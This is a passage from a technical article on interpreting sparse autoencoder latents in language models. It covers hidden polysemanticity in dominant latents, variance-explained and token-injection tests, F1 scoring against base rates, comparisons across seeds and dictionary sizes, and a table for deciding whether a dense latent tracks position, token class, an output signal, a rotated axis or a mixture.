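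Comparing several texts that contain the same two ideas could help distinguish the two explanations. If the pair represents a general property, casino facts should always fall at the same end of the line and the search for a buyer at the other. If the pair is a register, the two ideas could switch ends, perhaps depending on which came first. Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they say a general property is difficult to rule out. The steering experiment shows that some of these directions influence which part of a text the model continues, but not that they take on a new meaning each time.

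### Hidden polysemanticity in the most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang propose that an autoencoder's latents should be atomic interpretable units that match concepts one-to-one. A dictionary can fall short of this despite a good average interpretability score if the latents that contribute most to its reconstructions mix concepts, a problem they call hidden polysemanticity. Frequent latents could easily contribute that much. In the median autoencoder they examined, the ten most frequent latents together supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some autoencoders the share exceeded 30%.

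They compare test scores at different levels of dominance, but do not classify individual latents as polysemantic or count them. After excluding latents that fired on too few sequences, they sampled 20 from each quarter of each autoencoder's dominance ranking. A language model explained each latent in at most 15 words, based on its 20 strongest sequences, and then used the explanation to rank three new examples with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of rankings that are completely correct, and random guessing would give 17%.

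Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it does not appear consistently in larger models. For three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant latents scored lower in only 42–50% of autoencoders, about what chance would give. For Gemma 2 9B, they scored lower in 75%.

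These scores do not directly show whether polysemanticity rises with firing frequency. Dominant latents fire more often than others, so Zhang and Wang matched each one with a less dominant latent with a similar frequency rank. The gap in scores was 1.6 percentage points before matching and 2.0–2.5 after. They conclude that frequency alone does not explain the dominant latents' lower scores.

That conclusion seems right for the dictionary as a whole, but the comparison is weak evidence about dense latents. Even the strictest matching allowed ranks to differ by five percentile points, which is about 800 places in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The 100 dense latents in the earlier example occupy only the top 100 places. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens could therefore be matched with one that fires on 2%.

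The samples also contain few dense latents. If all 100 dense latents were in the most dominant quarter, a random sample of 20 latents from that quarter would include about 0.5 dense latents on average, or somewhat more after excluding rarely active latents.

Comparing designs gives a rough indication of the effect of frequency. The table shows their scores alongside the mean firing frequency implied by each design's median L0. PAnneal is a ReLU design that changes its sparsity penalty during training.

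| Design | Mean firing frequency | Score, most dominant quarter | Score, other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.3% | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| Matryoshka | 0.5% | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| TopK | 0.6% | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| PAnneal | 1.3% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Standard ReLU | 2.2% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 3.0% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 17.3% | 60.8% | 59.1% |

The dominant latents score lower only in the first five designs. In the two with the highest mean frequency, the gap disappears mainly because the less dominant latents also score poorly. We would expect this if frequent firing lowered scores throughout a dictionary, although PAnneal does not fit the pattern well. The designs also differ in their training and in the language models they cover, so the table is only weak evidence about frequency. Zhang and Wang instead attribute the missing gap to a high L0, which spreads activation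 over so many latents that dominance no longer means much.

### What kind of failure the scores detect

A low score does not necessarily mean that a latent mixes concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that successful prediction does not prove a latent has only one meaning, since an explanation could list five unrelated triggers and still predict the latent well. This is one reason they limit the length of explanations.

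They also tested whether the word limit on explanations was itself lowering the scores of dominant latents. On 28 autoencoders, they raised the limit from 15 words to 30 and then to 60. Explanations became longer and scores improved slightly overall, but the gap hardly changed, going from 4.5 points at 15 words to 4.8 at 60. If most of the low-scoring latents had two or three nameable meanings, we would expect the longer explanations to list them and the gap to shrink.

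In another check, they selected two autoencoders with large gaps of 9.5 and 11.8 points and scored the same latents with a yes-or-no test of whether a marked token activates the latent. The gaps disappeared, so the explanations of dominant latents were about as good as the others at predicting whether a latent fired, but worse at predicting how strongly it fired. This looks more like unclear weak activation than a mixture of a few distinct concepts, though two selected autoencoders are not enough for a general conclusion.

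The explanations suggest something similar. Some high-scoring dominant latents had simple grammatical descriptions, such as commas that separate items in a list. Many low-scoring ones had descriptions about XML tags and their attributes. XML is a coherent topic, so the reason for the low scores isn't obvious. These latents may fire most strongly on XML, which fills the sequences used to write the explanations, and less strongly on unrelated text.

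The size of the gap also depends heavily on which language models write and judge the explanations. With two models tested in each role, the average gap on six autoencoders ranged from 3 to 19 points, always in the same direction.

Looking for mixtures can also miss the opposite problem, in which several latents share one meaning. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In a TopK autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the latents fire together on only 7 tokens, out of 316 and 57 firings in total. Adding either direction to the residual stream on 18 prompts where neither latent was active raised the logit for "aim" as the next word by about 0.6 on average.

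Each of these latents would look monosemantic in excerpts, but they have nearly the same effect on this word. A frequency penalty might produce this pattern by splitting a single dense latent.

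## Tests that separate one meaning from several

Incoherent excerpts can come from a latent with one meaning, and consistent excerpts can come from a latent with several. No single test tells the two apart, but several tests together often can. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. Measure the latent's firing frequency on varied text.
2. Calculate how much of its firing position and token class explain, then vary each while holding the other fixed.
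3. Read examples from every activation level, and score the explanation they suggest.
4. Look for an antipodal partner.
5. Compare autoencoders with different seeds and dictionary sizes.
6. Inspect the effect of the decoder direction on the output.
7. Intervene on the model.

Sun and colleagues used a separate automated test for each class of dense latent and say they do not expect these tests to be perfect. None of the tests can identify a latent that mixes several meanings. A latent that fails all of them is therefore unexplained, but not necessarily polysemantic.

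### Frequency on varied text

A latent that fires on 30% of a mixed dataset might fire on 30% of every kind of text, or it might fire on 90% of the program code that makes up a third of the dataset and on nothing else. Only the first case requires us to look for a property that all text shares. Researchers should therefore report the frequency for each source separately, along with the context length and the activation threshold.

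Comparing different kinds of text also helps to identify position signals. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded how often neurons in Meta's OPT models were active at each position in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and program code. Some neurons had the same pattern in all three. The three sources share little vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the neurons follow position rather than content. The neurons could still be responding to something else that increases along any text, such as the amount of information the model has accumulated.

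This step cannot show how many meanings a latent has. A latent with several meanings could fire at similar rates everywhere, while the dialogue latent from the first section has one meaning but fires at very uneven rates.

### Variance explained by groups

Let $F$ be 1 on tokens where the latent fires and 0 elsewhere. Its average is the firing frequency $\nu$, and its variance is $\nu(1-\nu)$, which is 0.21 for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens. Now divide the tokens into groups, for example by position. If group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of the tokens and the latent fires on a share $r_g$ of them, the groups explain this fraction of the variance:

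$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_g w_g\,(r_g-\nu)^2}{\nu(1-\nu)}$$

The result is 1 if the latent fires on all or none of the tokens in each group, and 0 if it fires at the same rate in every group. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applied the same idea to activation strength. It measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears after conditioning on position in the sentence and, separately, on the identity of the current token. Many of the neurons it ranked as most important had activations that varied with position.

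The table shows three invented latents, each with a firing frequency of 30%.

| Latent | Groups | Firing rate in each group | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thirds of the context | 90%, 0%, 0% | 86% |
| B | Content words, other tokens (half each) | 55%, 5% | 30% |
| C | Either of these groupings | 30% in every group | 0% |

For latent A, the numerator is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.3)^2 = 0.18$, and dividing by 0.21 gives 86%. For latent B, both groups are 25 percentage points from the average, so the numerator is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

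Voita and colleagues instead used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether a neuron is active. They counted a neuron as positional if its mutual information with position exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a unit active on 30% of tokens reaches this cutoff when position explains only about 10% of its variance. A unit active on 1% of tokens has a total uncertainty of 0.056, so position would have to determine its activity almost completely for it to reach the cutoff. A fixed cutoff is therefore lenient for dense latents and strict for rare ones. Variance explained does not have this problem, because it is a share of each latent's own variance.

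$R^2$ rises by chance as the number of groups increases. If firing is unrelated to the groups, a sample of $N$ independent tokens in $G$ groups gives an average $R^2$ of about $(G-1)/(N-1)$. With one group for each distinct vocabulary item, a sample of 200,000 tokens containing 20,000 distinct items would give about 10%. Estimating the groups' firing rates on some documents and testing them on others corrects for this.

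### Why neither a remainder nor a high score is proof

Position leaves 14% of latent A's variance unexplained, but this need not come from a second meaning. Dividing the context into thirds may be too coarse. If the latent fires on every token in the first 30% of the context and nowhere else, its rates across the thirds are exactly 90%, 0% and 0%, and dividing the context into tenths would explain all of the variance.

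Latent B has a larger remainder because it fires on only about half of the content words. It might respond to a narrower class, or fire only when a second condition also holds. Suppose another latent, also with a frequency of 30%, fires on every content word in the first 60% of the context and nowhere else. Token class alone explains 43% of its variance, and position alone (whether the token is in the first 60%) explains 29%. Grouping tokens by both class and position explains all of it. Testing each property separately would leave a large remainder, even though a short rule describes the latent perfectly.

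A latent can have a single meaning and an $R^2$ of zero, as latent C does. A latent could fire equally often in each third of the context and on every class of word whether it represents dialogue, affects the model's certainty, or mixes 60 rare concepts.

A latent can also have a second meaning despite a high $R^2$. Suppose a latent fires on every token in the first 27% of the context and on every token of text about football, which makes up 4% of the rest. Its frequency is again 30%. With fine enough groups, position explains 87% of the variance, about as much as the thirds explained for latent A, but one firing in ten is due to football rather than position. A correlation can likewise be high even if an unrelated topic also activates the latent.

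Researchers should calculate the variance explained for activation strength as well as for firing. The previous section described a latent that fires at strength 50 on first tokens and at strength 1 on scattered later ones. Whether a token comes first explains more than 99% of the variance in this latent's activation strength but only 6% of the variance in whether it fires. Comparing the two figures shows that the unexplained firings are weak.

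### Changing one property at a time

Position, wording and topic change together in ordinary text, so a latent that tracks one can appear to track another. The most direct control for position is to add different amounts of text before the same passage and compare the latent's activations on that passage's tokens. If the latent tracks position, its activation should depend on the length of the added text and not on its subject. Using repeated filler in some trials would also separate position from accumulated information.

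In GPT-2, researchers can also shift a passage without adding text by giving its first token the position vector for the 50th position and numbering the rest from there. This has no effect in models with rotary embeddings, because the distances between tokens stay the same. Those models can detect a later position only if the earlier tokens are present.

Sun and colleagues tested a paragraph latent by inserting line breaks, which change the distance from the last newline but leave the words almost unchanged. A useful comparison would be to insert another token, such as a comma, in the same places, because any insertion disturbs the text a little.

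If altering the text is impractical, one can compare identical tokens at different positions. If a latent fires on 60% of the occurrences of "the" early in the context and on 10% of those near the end, the word itself cannot explain the difference. Testing sentence position takes more care, because "The" at the start of a sentence and "the" in the middle are different tokens. Names work better for this test because they are always capitalized. Comparing identical tokens is still a weaker control than moving a whole passage, because the surrounding words differ.

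Testing for token class requires the opposite comparison, which keeps the token the same and changes its class. "Will" is a noun in "she left a will" and an auxiliary verb in "she will leave". A latent for content words should fire on the noun but not on the auxiliary. A latent that fires on both may be responding to the spelling.

### Placing trigger tokens in unrelated text

Another control is to insert the tokens that seem to activate a latent into text on a different subject. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier studies had found latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text and interpreted them as reasoning features. But reasoning text also tends to contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so Ma and colleagues tested whether such words alone were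 enough to activate the latents.

One study covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, it selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. For each latent, it found the tokens and short token sequences with the highest average activation, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. The methods included placing three tokens at the beginning, scattering them, replacing existing words with them, and inserting them with the words that usually come before them.

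They then compared the latent's highest activation in texts with and without the insertions, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the largest effect from any method, and counted a latent as at least weakly token-driven if $d$ was 0.2 or more and the difference was statistically significant. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the latents met these criteria.

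A second test covered 248 of the latents that the insertions had barely affected. A language model proposed what each latent detected, then tried to write non-reasoning text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. Non-reasoning text counted as a success if it activated the latent above half of its maximum on the original examples, and a paraphrase did if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

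This is strong evidence that a difference between two kinds of text is not enough to establish what a latent represents. The figure of zero is harder to interpret, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each type, and many latents with an accepted meaning might fail this test too. Running the procedure on some of those latents would show how strict it is. Ma and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out latents that mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning. Token injection can refute a proposed explanation, but it cannot show how many meanings a latent has.

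The method needs two changes for dense latents. First, a latent that fires independently on 30% of tokens is almost certain to fire somewhere in a 64-token text, the length used in the study, so the highest activation in the text is a poor measure. The test should instead compare activations on the inserted tokens and those just after them. Second, inserting randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the effect comes from the disruption. These changes mattered less in the original study because many of its autoencoders came from Gemma Scope 2, which Google trained with a frequency penalty, so they probably had few dense latents.

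The modified test suits the latent for early positions and football. If a few football terms activate the latent late in a text about cooking, position cannot be its only trigger.

### Examples from every activation level

Reading only the examples that activate a latent most strongly can hide what it does at lower activations. Quirke and colleagues avoided this by drawing examples from all ten deciles of its activation.

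The number of examples also matters. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of firings, 10 random examples miss it 35% of the time, while 40 miss it only 1.5% of the time. If it accounts for 2%, even 40 examples miss it 45% of the time.

Reading the exceptions to a proposed rule is more efficient. After the first 27% of the context, the position-and-football latent fires only on text about football, so reading a few of those firings would reveal the second trigger. The exceptions should include tokens where the rule predicts firing but the latent does not fire, and each example should be labeled with its position in the context. Even then, examples may not reveal an effect on the output or a meaning that depends on the context.

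### Scoring an explanation against the base rate

An explanation is useful if it predicts firing on new text, but accuracy can make a bad explanation look good. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, the prediction "never fires" is already 70% accurate. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are correct, and recall is the share of actual firings that the explanation predicts. The F1 score combines them:

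$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table applies these measures to the three invented latents.

| Latent and explanation | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, "never fires" | 70% | Undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Any of the three, "always fires" | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.46 |
| A, "first third of the context" | 97% | 90% | 100% | 0.95 |
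| B, "content words" | 75% | 55% | 92% | 0.69 |
| C, "first third of the context" | 57% | 30% | 33% | 0.32 |

"Content words" is barely more accurate than "never fires" as an explanation of latent B. Precision and recall show that it is too broad, because it predicts nearly all of the actual firings but also many that don't happen.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both kinds of error with a neuron that activates on pets. In its small set of pictures, the explanation "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cats, while "animal" has perfect recall but also covers bears and flamingos. A latent with several meanings often produces the first kind of error, because an explanation that names only one of them misses the rest. High precision with low recall is therefore a reason to look for a second trigger, though the explanation may instead describe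 a single meaning too narrowly.

One study tested 18 measures for scoring explanations by altering the labels for the correct concept. One test deleted half of the positive labels, and the other doubled their number by adding random ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and two related measures passed. Accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests. Scoring on a mixture of the strongest and random examples also failed, because it penalizes overly broad explanations too little. Google DeepMind's interpretability scores by frequency used a rank correlation on a similar mixture, so they may share this weakness.

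Many of the failures occur mainly with rare concepts. In theoretical tests with concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, doubling the number of labels lowered every measure except recall. AUC, which Sun and colleagues used for parts of speech, is likewise a better measure for dense latents than for rare ones because it penalizes overly broad explanations more when the latent is dense. If a latent fires on 30% of tokens, an explanation that covers all of its firings but is twice as broad as it should be has an AUC of 0.79, compared with 1 for the correct explanation. If the latent fires on only 0.1% of tokens, the broad explanation has an AUC of 0.9995.

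The score also depends on which silent examples the test includes. Quirke and colleagues describe a latent for "search" and related words whose explanation received perfect scores, even though the latent was silent on some of these words in the excerpts. Their test drew silent examples at random, so it was unlikely to detect the problem. If search words made up 0.1% of tokens and a latent fired on half of them, only about one in 40 random samples of 50 silent tokens would include a search word.

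A harder test would choose silent examples that resemble the active ones. For latent B, these would be the content words on which it does not fire. Choosing examples this way changes the base rate, so the resulting precision does not apply to ordinary text. It is best to report scores for both kinds of sample.

Balanced test sets change the base rate too. If the feature fires in half of the excerpts, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.67. Quirke and colleagues report the same average F1 for continuous transcoders on SmolLM2-1.7B when the task is to classify whole excerpts. The explanations may still have been informative, because precision and recall of 67% each also give an F1 of 0.67, but F1 alone cannot distinguish this case from answering "yes" every time.

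### Partners, seeds and dictionary sizes

If a dense latent has an antipodal partner, it makes sense to test them together by subtracting one activation from the other. If one fires early in the context and the other late, the difference may track position across the whole context. If the partner's firing is unrelated to position, the line they share may carry two signals, or the partner may only be picking up interference from other features. Even if the two latents are exactly antipodal, their shared line may not align with the directions of the underlying features.

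Comparing seeds can help to identify misaligned axes, as long as there is a suitable baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another model. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's activations within each layer:

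$$\text{excess}_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}(a_i, b_j) - \max_j \operatorname{corr}(a_i, \tilde b_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $b_j$ are the activations in the other model, and $\tilde b_j$ are the rotated ones. The excess is averaged over the other four models. In a medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, but they fired less often than others in the same layer, so the result may not apply to frequently active units.

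For dense latents, the baseline could be random rotations of the second autoencoder's latents within their dense subspace. If the actual latents matched the first autoencoder's no better than the rotated ones did, the individual directions would probably be arbitrary, even if both autoencoders found the same subspace. If they matched much better, training would be converging on particular directions, though every run could still converge on the same wrong ones.

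Suppose two independent signals of equal variance, one of them position, have perpendicular directions, and two decoder directions each lie at 45 degrees to both. Position explains only half of the variance in the projection onto each decoder direction, but a weighted sum of the two projections recovers it completely. To test whether a known property is spread across dense latents in this way, one can predict it from all the dense latents in a dictionary together, then check the prediction on new documents. An equal number of ordinary latents that account for the same amount of variance should serve as a control.

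Changing the dictionary size tests whether a latent mixes several features. If it mixes them because the dictionary is too small, a larger dictionary should give them separate latents. The number of latents active at once should still suit the data, since a poor choice can cause mixing at any dictionary size. A general property can also split in a larger dictionary, as with commas in lists, dates and code, so researchers need to check whether the new latents have different directions and effects.

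*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a toy model in which the probability that features occur together determines how much an optimal autoencoder mixes them. If this applies to real models, researchers who suspect that a feature mixes several meanings should also check how often those meanings appear together in the training text. This frequency can make a mixture more or less plausible but cannot confirm it.

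### Effects on the output

The unembedding can reveal that a latent with incoherent excerpts has a simple effect on the output, as it did for alphabet latents. In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which would be years in ordinary text.

To find such neurons, they calculated the kurtosis of each neuron's effects across the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, so it can identify directions that strongly affect a small set of tokens, even if those tokens don't share a first letter. It can miss broad effects, such as a change in the model's certainty. Like the alphabet test, it also misses effects that pass through later layers.

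To test these indirect effects, one can remove the latent's direction or add more of it, then measure how the predictions change on real text. Sun and colleagues used both methods, to test effects on certainty and to steer context-binding latents. The control should be a direction that accounts for similar variance.

The size of an intervention's effect is weak evidence about whether a latent has a clear meaning. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and deleted one group at a time. Deleting a group had a similar effect on the model's loss for all but two groups, which had very high scores. Steering can be equally uninformative. When Ma and colleagues strengthened one supposed reasoning latent, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. This could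 mean that the latent matters for reasoning, or only that a large change to the activations disrupted the model.

For a suspected mixture, comparing the kind of effect is more useful. One could remove the direction of the position-and-football latent on early tokens in some trials and on late football tokens in others. If the predictions change in similar ways, later layers may be using the direction for a single purpose that no one has identified. If they change in different ways, the latent may have two functions, but a single signal can also have different effects in different contexts. Repeating the test on early tokens from several unrelated subjects would show how much the effect varies when the supposed meaning stays the same.

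### From results to a verdict

Calling a latent a mixture requires positive evidence for at least two meanings, not just a failure to find a single meaning. Of the three invented latents, only A is close to a verdict, and only if finer position groups explain the remainder and its activation changes when a passage moves. B still needs a narrower class or a second condition, and C needs tests of its effect on the output.

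| Verdict | Results that support it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Fine position groups explain most of the firing, in several kinds of text. Moving a passage changes the activation on the same words. | The firings that position does not predict share a topic. |
| Token class | The class predicts firing with high precision and recall at all positions, including against similar silent tokens. | The latent fires on only part of the class, or only under a second condition. |
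| Output signal | The direction affects a coherent set of tokens or the model's certainty, and removing it has the expected effect on real text. | Removing other directions with similar variance has the same effect. |
| Rotated axis | A property partly explains several dense latents, and a combination of them predicts it well on new text. The subspace recurs across seeds, but the individual latents do not. | Equally many ordinary latents with similar variance predict the property as well. |
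| Mixture | Two or more unrelated triggers each activate the latent in controlled text. A larger dictionary gives them separate latents with different directions and effects. | The triggers share a general property, or the model uses the direction in the same way for all of them. |
| Undecided | Position and class explain little, the examples show no stable pattern, and interventions have no clear effect. | Any of the other patterns appears in new tests. |
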